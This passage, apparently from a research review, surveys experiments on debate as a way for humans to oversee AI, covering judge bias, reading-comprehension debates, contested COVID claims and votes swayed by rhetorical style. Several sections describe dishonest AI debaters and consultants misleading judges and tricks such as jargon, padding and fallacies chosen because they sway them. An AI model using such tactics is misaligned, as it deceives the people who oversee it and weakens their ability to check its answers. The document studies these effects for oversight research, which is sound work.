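Biases can also cancel out. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. None of the later models significantly favoured White names, and most favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. If debate left some judges biased and pushed others too far the other way, the average gap could be zero. Comparing the decisions within each pair is more informative. GPT-3.5-turbo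 treated the two applicants differently in 1,396 pairs, preferring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. If those two counts had been equal, there would have been no gap, but the name would still have decided about one case in 17. Researchers can't count pairs this way when each human judge sees only one version.

The best remedy is to include applicants of clearly different quality and check that judges still prefer the better ones. Webster asked three recruiters to score his three résumés, and every recruiter ranked them in the intended order, though their scores varied. It also helps to compare the gap between groups at each level of quality, because a single average would hide any difference between levels. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, a better résumé raised callbacks from 8.50% to 10.79% for White names but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black names.

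### What can stand in for an answer key

The founders' proposals contain three tests for when the right answer isn't known. They check whether experts agree, whether a feature that everyone considers irrelevant makes no difference to the verdict, and whether verdicts stop changing as the debate goes on.

| Substitute | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expert agreement | A judge whom a liar has talked out of the agreed answer | Mistakes that the experts share |
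| Indifference to an irrelevant feature | A verdict that depends on that feature | Mistakes that appear in both versions of the case |
| Verdicts that settle | A debate that ended too soon | A judge who has settled on the wrong answer |

Of the three, expert agreement comes closest to an answer key, but it can make moral progress look like error. Aristotle held that some people are slaves by nature. A test that used his school's opinions as the answer key would have marked a judge wrong for being persuaded to reject that view. Relying on expert agreement also limits researchers to questions on which experts agree, and these are rarely the moral questions people most want help with. Expert ratings of individual arguments, like those Cooper and colleagues collected, allow for disagreement about the conclusion but don't establish which conclusion is right.

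Testing for indifference to a feature doesn't require knowing the right verdict, but it does require the moral premise that the feature shouldn't count. Almost everyone accepts that premise for names on résumés. In the case of the hospital with one dose and two patients, researchers could swap the patients' names and expect the same verdict. They couldn't do this with the patients' ages, because people disagree about whether age should count. The same goes for whether a death results from an act or an omission. The test is therefore good at catching prejudices that people already recognise as prejudices, but it can't find new ones.

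On any question, researchers can check whether judges' verdicts settle, because the check requires no moral premise and no experts. Verdicts that are still swinging at the end are a warning, but settled ones are harder to interpret. If the share of judges who side with Alice goes 70%, 45%, 52%, 51% over four rounds, the judges may have heard everything that matters. They may also be tired, the debaters may share a blind spot, or a prejudice may have survived every argument against it. A judge whom no argument could move would have the most stable verdicts, so it would help to look for movement in the early rounds as well as stability in the later ones.

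These checks would be more convincing together, because they miss different things. A form of debate would be unlikely to shrink the name gap, keep the preference for qualified applicants and produce verdicts that changed and then settled, all by accident. Irving and Askell also thought researchers might have to accept relative results. Showing that one form of debate is reliably better than another may be easier than showing that either finds the truth, and they expected the comparison to hold up better as AI systems improve.

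### Selecting and training judges

Irving and Askell suspected that debate amplifies the judge's abilities, in which case better judges would help a great deal. They looked to the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting. Tetlock found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Working in teams improved their forecasts further, and a short course on probability still helped forecasters in general a year or two later. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges" in the same way.

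Judges could be selected for low belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. Many people accept the argument "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers," although the same reasoning would make dogs flowers, since dogs need water too. Irving and colleagues cite research by Stanovich and West, who could partly predict this bias from tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness. They were mildly surprised by another study they cite, in which strong negative emotions reduced the bias. Judges may therefore not do best when debaters stick to calm, factual statements, and Irving and Askell left that question to experiment.

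Selecting forecasters is simple because events eventually show who was right. When an audience member asked who would evaluate the judges, Askell answered that researchers should do it before the AI training starts, on questions with verifiable answers. This helps with moral questions only if skill at judging debates carries over between subjects. Irving and Askell didn't know whether it does. Expertise often fails to transfer, they noted, but they thought that skill at evaluating arguments might. Researchers could use the résumé test to find out, by picking the best and worst judges of physics debates and checking whether the best ones also show a smaller name gap.

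Selecting people directly for their moral verdicts is riskier. Irving and Askell suggest comparing judges with one another, with people who had longer to think, or with known experts, but warn that any such filter could introduce its own bias. In the hospital case, a filter based on the majority view might remove everyone who preferred a coin toss. The remaining judges would agree more, and the researchers might mistake this for an improvement.

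Irving and Askell couldn't rule out that training would require tens of millions of short judgments from tens of thousands of people. Askell imagined a large pool of vetted and trained judges, because more data from prejudiced or dishonest judges might not help.

### Declining to answer

Irving and Askell call giving up on a question their "most powerful intervention". If experiments showed that people judge some kinds of moral question badly, developers could train judges to recognise those questions, as well as letting debaters say they don't know the answer. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving said debate might have to leave open questions such as the long-term future of humanity. He said he wouldn't trust even a process of long reflection if it concluded that people should make their present values permanent. He also called it "a very strong assumption" that such decisions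 can wait.

An experiment would have to score refusals as well as verdicts, because a refusal can be biased too. If judges keep asking for more information about Lakisha but call Emily without asking for more, the name has affected the decision, even if every verdict they give is fair.

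## Does debate help people judge questions about an unseen text?

Irving and Askell wanted test questions with known answers, debaters who know more than the judge, and more evidence than fits into a debate. Researchers found all three in reading comprehension, where debaters read a short story that the judge hasn't read and argue about what happens in it. This is called information asymmetry because the debaters differ from the judge in what they have seen, not in how well they reason. Much of the evidence that debate helps human judges comes from such experiments, but none of them tested questions about what is right or good.

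### The QuALITY questions

The stories and questions come from *QuALITY*, a dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built to test how well language models understand long texts. They hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. The writers read articles of up to 6,000 words, mostly science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s, and wrote questions with four possible answers.

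Two groups of people then tried each question. Three or five people read the whole text with no time limit. They also said whether the question had a single best answer and which wrong answer was the most tempting. Another five people had 40 seconds to skim or search the text. If most of these five got a question wrong, it went into the hard half of the dataset (3,360 of the 6,737 questions). When new readers answered a sample without a time limit, their majority answer matched the official one on 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the hard ones.

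The official answer is therefore the one most careful readers chose, and the story doesn't always state it outright. One question asks about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped some people. The correct answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the tempting wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Debate experiments usually keep the correct answer and one tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

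### Arguments that did not help

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports the earliest of these experiments, in which the two sides never replied to each other. Fourteen professional writers each argued for an assigned answer in up to 500 characters and attached one to three excerpts from the story. When a judge chose a writer's answer, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

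The judges were 194 online workers, three to a question. They had 90 seconds with the story open. They saw either the story alone, the story with excerpts for both answers, or the story with the excerpts and the arguments. With the story alone, they were right 62.5% to 70.2% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding the excerpts raised their accuracy to between 72.3% and 74.0%. Adding the arguments as well lowered it to between 67.7% and 71.7%.

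The researchers suspected that the arguments failed because neither side had to answer the other. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they had new writers attack the existing arguments, again with excerpts. They tried out 32 judges and kept the better half, who had five minutes per judgment and could decline to answer.

After seeing excerpts from both rounds but no arguments, judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The researchers then changed the bonuses so that declining to answer paid better unless a judge was at least 75% sure. Judges were then wrong about 13% to 14% of the time, with or without the arguments. The arguments made no statistically significant difference to any of these results. Poor writing probably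 wasn't the cause, since two people who graded a sample of the arguments gave them more than 7 out of 10 on average.

A genuine quotation can be used to support a wrong answer, as the alien ship example shows. Both writers quoted the line where the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. One took it as plain evidence that the ship serves its masters. The other said that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters. In the second round, an opponent could reply that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but a judge with the story open could also have found this by searching for the words.

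### A judge who cannot look

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. They also replaced the online workers with 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, who served as both debaters and judges. On each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations. The software highlighted real quotations in yellow, so the judge knew those words were in the story. After each round, the judge wrote comments or questions, gave a probability for each answer, and decided whether to continue.

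The scoring gave judges a reason to report their doubts honestly. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had given the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they had continued the debate. A judge who continued twice and ended 80% sure of an answer scored −0.42 if it was correct and −2.42 if it was wrong. Any judge could get −1 by saying 50–50 at the start and stopping.

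Michael and colleagues also ran consultancies, and repeated both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human experts:

| Format | Sessions | Judge correct | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The gap between human debate and human consultancy has a p-value of 0.04, so a gap this large would turn up about 4% of the time if the formats were equally good. That is fairly weak evidence for a single experiment. The calculation also treats the sessions as independent, although some shared a story or a question. The researchers started the consultancies in June 2023, four months after the debates, with a somewhat different mix of people, and they checked their result with partial controls for these differences.

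The judges' mistakes fit the theory, which makes the result more believable. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies where the judge chose wrongly, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opposing debater can produce that evidence. When debate judges chose wrongly, it was most often because they had overlooked a clear argument or because the honest debater had left out important evidence. Stronger debaters should leave out important evidence less often, but they would also be better at lying.

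GPT-4 argued poorly. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in the human debates. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who answered correctly more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

### More persuasive AI debaters

A few months later, AI debaters did much better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of hard science-fiction questions and had GPT-4-Turbo write up to 16 versions of each argument. Another copy, which hadn't seen the story, picked the version most likely to convince a judge. Julian Michael, who led the earlier study, told Quanta Magazine that the models had become good enough at debating for researchers to "start to see some results".

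Each debate had three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked it as verified only if the words matched exactly, apart from capitals and punctuation. The researchers recruited 30 human judges and kept 21 after a training and testing phase. In the main test, the judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
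|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Best AI judge (GPT-4-Turbo) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 60% comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the comparison with it is rougher. The 88% is close to the 89% that Pang and colleagues' readers achieved on hard questions with the text in front of them, although Khan and colleagues chose questions with especially clear answers. Judges' confidence was also a fairly good guide to their accuracy. When the researchers counted only verdicts in which a judge was at least 75% confident, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%.

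Khan and colleagues also held a tournament between 20 AI debaters and rated them by how often they won, using the Elo system from chess. They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself. The higher a debater's rating, the more often the judge reached the right answer. More persuasive debaters were better at defending both answers, but their advantage was greater when they had the correct one. With consultants, however, judges became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive.

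The trend is encouraging because developers don't need to know the correct answers to measure how often a debater wins. But nearly all the evidence for it comes from AI judges. With human judges, the researchers only checked that two weaker debaters led to less accurate verdicts than GPT-4-Turbo did. All the models had also been trained to be honest, and Khan and colleagues often saw debaters concede when assigned a wrong answer. A system without this reluctance to defend wrong answers might gain more from lying.

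One experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also shows the danger of a single persuasive adviser. Arguing for the truth helped AI persuaders less than it helped human ones, and the researchers suggest that this advantage may shrink further as AI systems become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues' debates suggest that adding an opponent can make the advantage grow instead, at least when both sides can quote from a story.

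### What changed between failure and success

| Experiment | Human judges | Judge's access to the story | Correct with debate | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 | 90 seconds | 68–72% | 72–74% with excerpts alone |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 | Up to 5 minutes | 72% | 75% with excerpts alone |
| Michael and colleagues | 19, who also debated | Quotations only | 84% | 74% with a consultant |
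| Khan and colleagues | 21 | Quotations only | 88% | 78% with a consultant, 60% with no help |

The last column matters as much as the one before it because the experiments made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments add anything to well-chosen excerpts from both sides. The later experiments tested whether two opponents are better than one untrustworthy expert. Debate could be better than a single untrustworthy expert and still add nothing to the excerpts. The later experiments didn't test that possibility with human judges, since none of them saw quotations without arguments.

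Khan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge did worst when debaters could argue but not quote. It did much better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, because free text gave the dishonest side more room to mislead. This matches what Parrish and colleagues found with people. Of the 16 human judges Khan and colleagues surveyed, 13 said they relied mostly on the quotations. I think much of the benefit in these experiments came from having two opponents search the story for evidence, and less from what they said about it.

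The quotations in Parrish and colleagues' earlier study were also genuine, because writers selected them by highlighting text in the story. But the judges in that study could open the story, so they needed the debaters less. If judges can't read the story, a dishonest debater could make up a different plot, as Khan and colleagues point out, and only verified quotations would expose it.

Michael and colleagues thought it also helped to let judges ask questions and continue the debate until they were satisfied. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate with or without asking questions, which surprised them because questions can steer a debate towards whatever is still unclear. Khan and colleagues' AI judges also did no better with more than two rounds. Longer debates may still matter for human judges, because a third of the mistakes in Michael and colleagues' human debates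 came from judges who stopped after one round or just after changing their minds.

The studies also differed in incentives and practice, but none varied these separately. Parrish and colleagues' online workers earned 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents if they were right, and typically spent less than a minute on each. Michael and colleagues paid their judges by the hour, ranked them on a leaderboard and told them the correct answer after every debate. Khan and colleagues' judges had five weeks of preliminary experiments before the main test. Any of this could have made judges more careful. The debaters' skill probably mattered too. GPT-4 debaters showed no advantage over consultants in 2023, but better-prompted ones with a choice of 16 arguments showed one a few months later.

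### Debates with no hidden text

Khan and colleagues had first tried debate on ordinary exam questions, where debaters and judge saw the same material, and it mostly failed. Across ten sets of questions with GPT-4 in every role, debate beat the best simpler method on only one, a test of common misconceptions. A weaker judge, Claude 2, did no better on exam questions after reading GPT-4's debates than when it answered alone. The judge could ignore the debate and rely on its own knowledge, which it can't do with a story it has never seen.

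Kenton and colleagues tested this more systematically on nine sets of questions, with AI judges only. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. The other six had no hidden material and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models of varying ability were the judges.

Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks. With a hidden article, it also beat answering without help for every judge except the weakest. Simply giving the judge the article worked better still. On text questions without a hidden article, the results depended on the judge:

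| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues put most weight on the two judges in the middle, since the weakest may not have been able to follow a debate and the strongest knew as much as the debaters. The results for those two suggest that debate helps a little or not at all. This may be because developers train models to answer questions, not to judge arguments, so practice at judging might help. The models also date from 2024. More recent experiments, including *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), use debaters that are more capable than the judge instead of hiding a text from the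 judge.

The evidence for debate was clearer in a more realistic variant. In Kenton and colleagues' study, one debater argued for the answer it would have chosen anyway, and an opponent argued against it. The first debater's choice was right for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of question. When it was wrong, judges caught the error much more often than with a lone consultant who had chosen the same way, but they also rejected more correct answers. So an opponent can be useful even when it doesn't raise overall accuracy, if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

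### What could replace the story in a moral dispute?

In the successful experiments, a verified quotation proved what the story said, and the debaters knew more than the judge because they had read the story. The judge also had no reason to favour either answer. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, judges started out giving each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct. In experiments such as *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges may already have a reason to favour one answer. On a value question, it is also unclear whether a quotation can serve as proof and whether the debaters know more than the judge.

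In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) described the goal of this research as getting reliable answers to factual questions that no person could otherwise answer. Michael and colleagues warned that debate might work differently on ethical questions. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) rejected the argument that a truthful AI system could simply tell people the right thing to do. He doesn't think anyone has a way to supervise such answers.

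Knowing the established objections to moral claims could give debaters something like the advantage of having read the story. An AI system may have learned from thousands of pages of moral philosophy that the judge has never read. Suppose one debater claims that an act can be wrong only if it is worse for some particular person. The other can point out a consequence that philosophers have long found troubling and that a judge could easily have missed. If a policy ruins the climate but also changes who meets whom, the people who suffer in 200 years would otherwise never have been born, so on this view the policy wrongs none of them.

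But quoting a philosopher, like quoting the medical ethicists' code of practice, doesn't show who is right. Once the judge understands the objection, the debaters have no further hidden evidence about whether it succeeds, and the judge is in much the same position as the judges in Kenton and colleagues' debates without an article. A story is also finite, so a debater who has read all of it can be certain that it never mentions bounty hunters. Nobody can be equally sure that there is no good objection to a moral view, so an opponent's failure to produce one is weaker evidence that none exists.

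The judge's own earlier commitments are easier to check. Suppose a judge is inclined to let the clinic sell its patients' records because the patients will never find out. A debater then quotes what the same judge wrote a month ago, that a landlord may not read a tenant's diary even if the tenant never learns of it. Software could verify that quotation as easily as one from a story, and the judge would have to explain why the cases differ or give up one of the two views.

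The quotation doesn't settle which belief to give up. The judge might decide that the diary was harmless after all, whereas a reader can't change page 12 of a story to fit page 30. The debaters also have less of an advantage, because they are reminding the judge of something the judge already believes. Even accurate quotations wouldn't stop debaters from getting a judge to commit to a framing of the question that leads to an answer against the judge's own interests, which is a danger that worries Michael and colleagues.

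The value questions most like questions about a story are those on which people agree once they know the facts. Researchers could hide from the judge a 40-page case file about a doctor who overrode a patient's refusal of treatment, choosing a case in which everyone who reads the whole file thinks the doctor was wrong. Page 31 might record that the patient fully understood the risks. The debaters would quote the file, and the judge would decide whether the doctor acted wrongly. Debate would probably help here for the same reasons it helps with science fiction stories. The test would also have the same kind of answer key as QuALITY, the agreement of careful readers. But if those readers were evenly divided, the judge could learn everything in the file from the debaters' quotes and still not know who was right.

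## Can debate correct judges who hold a view or are swayed by style?

Most judges in the story experiments began with no opinion, but judges of a moral question usually have one. Irving and colleagues raise the possibility that people believe whatever they want to hear. They worry partly that debaters will skip any premise they both accept. If the judge rejects that premise, neither debater has a reason to defend it, and the judge may dismiss a good argument because of it. Irving and colleagues also expected skilled debaters to try to influence the judge's prejudices, which would help if prejudices are easier to weaken than to strengthen, and do harm otherwise.

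The closest experiments with human judges use factual questions with known answers. In some, the judges already have a belief about the subject, and in another, one debater argues in a manipulative style.

### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited judges with opposed beliefs about Covid-19 for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). They surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68, half of whom held mainstream scientific views and half of whom believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work. The judges decided whether claims were true or false, such as the claim that infected people without symptoms may carry as much virus as those with symptoms. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific articles.

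Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds and could cite web pages, and the judge could question either copy. The researchers had collected misinformation as well as reliable sources, so the dishonest side had real pages to quote. A genuine quotation was therefore much weaker evidence than it was in the story experiments.

| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
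|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Mainstream judges' final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy (p < 0.01). For sceptical judges the difference was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

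About half of the mainstream judges' 15 points came from the harm consultants did. When a consultant argued against judges who had started out right, mainstream judges were still right at the end only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptical judges. People who distrust official advice may also be slower to trust a confident AI adviser.

The comparison with consultancy is weakened because the researchers didn't assign judges to the two formats at random. All 68 judges did consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Some of debate's advantage may therefore come from better and more practised judges. The gain from before a debate to after it is more reliable evidence, since it compares the same judges at both points.

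Sceptical judges were also right about 62% of the claims before any debate, almost as often as mainstream judges. A judge's general outlook on the pandemic hardly predicted whether they would get a particular claim wrong, so this was a mild test of whether debate can overcome an outlook.

Debate corrected fewer judges when they started out more confident. Among judges who began with the wrong answer, it corrected 61.5% of those whose confidence was below 40 out of 100, half of those between 40 and 70, and only a third of those above 70. Consultancy did at least as well with the most confident group, correcting 41.9%. Debate's clearer advantage was that it seldom led judges to abandon a correct answer. Among highly confident judges who began right, 13.1% ended up wrong after a debate, compared with 26.7% after a consultancy. People hold many moral views very firmly, so the one-third figure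 is probably the best guide to how often debate would correct a mistaken one, though it may be too high.

Rahman and colleagues used climate claims too, but showed them only to AI judges. They also gave AI judges the backgrounds and beliefs of the human judges. After a debate, these AI judges were right about 78.5% of the COVID-19 claims, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. But they reached the same verdict as the person they imitated only about two-thirds of the time, so they can't replace human judges in research on human prejudice.

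### Mistaken beliefs about unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues found that judges' general beliefs did predict their mistakes. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and ran five experiments with 507 people in total.

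On one topic, supersonic aircraft, judges first said whether they thought anyone had built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two statements about the 1970s. The true one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the United States funded exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable. The judges read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976. Its opponent replied that nobody can ban something "that doesn't functionally exist".

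In the main experiment, 92 people each judged one debate. Thirty-eight (41.3%) were right before the debate, and 53 (57.6%) were right afterwards (p = .028). Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. In a separate group of 80 people who each questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

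This is better evidence that debate improved people's judgment than that debate beat consultancy. The two groups started at different levels, and the difference of about 9 points between their final scores is within the margin of error of about 15.

| Judge's general belief | People | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Mistaken | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |

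People with a mistaken general belief improved most, though the group is too small for the gain to be significant by itself (p = .163). Confusion could have produced a similar gain, because people who start at 20% accuracy and then guess will end up near 50%. But confusion would also have lowered the other group's accuracy towards 50%, and that group improved, so the debates probably informed people. Those who began with the mistaken belief were still wrong more than half the time after the debates.

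These beliefs were also weak. Average confidence before the debate was 58 out of 100, and many people had probably never thought about the subject. The results may not apply to someone who has opposed euthanasia for 30 years.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different one on the same topic. For example, after the debate about American policy, they might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after, which is not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correction for the number of tests). The researchers take the similarity between 58.4% and the 57.6% in the main experiment as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the true difference could be around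 14 points in either direction, so this is still an open question. The answer matters for moral debates because a judge who has understood why a clinic shouldn't sell its patients' records should also see the problem with a landlord reading a tenant's diary.

The researchers avoided value questions on purpose. People tend to hold their strongest beliefs on subjects such as politics, where there is often no verifiable answer. The researchers point out that a debate might change those beliefs without improving anyone's judgment. They plan a separate study of such questions that would measure something other than accuracy, such as bias or fairness.

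Debate mostly didn't make AI judges more accurate. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = .068), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When told to hold a mistaken belief, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 13% correct to 8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 4% to 20%. These instructions asked the models both to keep to an assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave good reasons. A model that didn't change its answer may just have been following instructions, so the results are weak evidence about human conviction.

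### Do more judges help?

The remedies Irving and colleagues suggested for biased judges include majority voting and giving better judges more weight. Carro and colleagues tried both on data they already had, sorting people who had read the same debate into groups of three, so the people in a group never met.

The share of groups in which the majority was right rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the share rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant (p = .028). Most of the improvement came from reading the debate rather than from voting, since individuals in a similar pool of judges were right about 61% of the time without voting.

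Voting helped most when the majority of a group began with the correct general belief. With weighted votes, these groups' accuracy rose from 72.2% to 86.1%. Accuracy in groups where most began with the mistaken belief rose from 19.4% to 44.4%, but individuals who began with that belief reached the same final figure without voting. Condorcet's jury theorem would lead us to expect this of voters who are usually wrong.

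Discussing a debate after reading it did not measurably improve people's accuracy. When people discussed it in small online groups for three to ten minutes, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. When each person instead discussed it with two AI models, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

Discussion among AI judges could do harm. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an outvoted judge gave in more often when it had been assigned the correct general belief (25.8%) than the mistaken one (17.7%). Panels of seven judges drawn from different models and given different personal backgrounds did better, and discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers varied the models and backgrounds together, so it is unclear which helped.

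### When the judge knows what the AI thinks

In these debates, the judge didn't know which answer the AI system would have given without an assigned side. Someone using a chatbot usually does know, and may give that answer too much credit. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants could question an AI model, GPT-3.5, which they knew was right most of the time. Its own answer was right on three of the four questions. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers.

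Those who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%. That difference could be chance, and neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. Reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but the researchers found this in an analysis they hadn't planned. The benefit was probably cancelled out partly because people also became less willing to accept the model's correct answers.

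This was a weaker intervention than debate, because it presented two arguments without rebuttals. But it sets a useful standard, since oversight should do better than simply trusting the system. On a value question, nobody knows how often the system is right, so nobody can tell whether a judge would do better to trust it.

### Votes that style can buy

A judge with no prior opinion can still reach the wrong verdict because of how a debater argues. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured this with four short detective stories that the judges hadn't read. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story most often blamed. Neither debater could invent evidence.

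The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways:

- **Jargon:** legal or forensic terms that added nothing to the argument.
- **Length:** many more words, with one extra supporting reason.
- **Fallacies:** a recurring error such as a false dilemma, which presents two options as if there were no others.
- **Anchoring:** a case built around facts from the opening statement, so that the judge keeps returning to a first impression.

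The researchers manipulated the honest side's case as often as the dishonest side's, and 369 people each judged one debate. The side that spoke first won 66.9% of the votes when its own case had been manipulated and 49.7% when its opponent's had. Half of that difference, 8.6 points, is the average shift towards the manipulated side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the separate devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own.

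The researchers first had six AI models judge every manipulated debate, and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they wrote another version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of tricks preselected to work on an AI judge. The figure is a poor estimate of what ordinary jargon or padding does, but a reasonable guide to the effect of a debater that tests its arguments before using them. Khan and colleagues' debaters did something similar when they chose the most convincing of 16 drafts.

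On the other hand, the opponent never had a chance to respond to the tricks. The researchers left the other side's statements unchanged, so they were still replies to the original, plainer version. Nobody pointed out the false dilemma or put the jargon into ordinary words, which debate relies on an opponent to do. The experiment shows that judges often don't resist these tricks unaided, but not how much a good opponent would help them.

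The 88 judges who correctly identified the manipulated side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they picked the real culprit no more often, because the manipulated side was telling the truth in about half of the debates. The researchers asked judges about bias only after the verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Nearly half the judges of the unaltered debates also reported bias.

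In Liu and colleagues' debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, and confident judges were slightly more likely to side with the manipulated debater. Carro and colleagues, by contrast, found that judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. Weighting votes by confidence worked well in their study, but in Liu and colleagues' debates it might have given more weight to judges who were swayed by style.

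Together, the experiments suggest that debate can correct a mistaken belief, but that style can still sway votes in the same kind of debate. Debate raised accuracy by 16 points in Carro and colleagues' main experiment, and moving a trick from one side to the other changed about 17 votes in 100 in Liu and colleagues'. The tasks are too different to subtract one number from the other. If both debaters learned the same tricks, their effects might cancel out, but nobody in this study judged a debate in which both sides used them.

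Style is most dangerous when the arguments leave judges nearly evenly divided. If style costs an honest debater nine percentage points, one who would otherwise win 90% of the votes still wins with 81%, but one who would otherwise win 55% loses with 46%. A close split is quite likely when a moral debate comes down to weighing 30 extra years of life against an equal chance at the drug.

As with the names on résumés, researchers can look for this effect without knowing the right answer. They could write both Alice's and Bob's sides of the hospital debate in plain words and in legal language, then see whether judges tend to favor whichever side uses legal language.

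### Who speaks first

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the unaltered debates, at 75% against 32%. If speaking order caused this gap, it had a larger effect than the rhetorical devices did.

Speaking order may not explain why judges did better in some stories than others. Each story kept the same order throughout, with the honest side first in two stories and second in the other two, so comparing the orders also means comparing different stories. Among judges who explained their verdicts, 72% and 66% were right in the two stories where the honest side spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the other two. Those last two mysteries may have been harder. Four stories are too few to separate the effect of speaking order from that of difficulty.

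Evidence from AI judges suggests the opposite. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that they favored whichever debater spoke second. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by having the debaters write each round simultaneously, then producing a second version of every debate with the order reversed.

### Heel marks in the carpet

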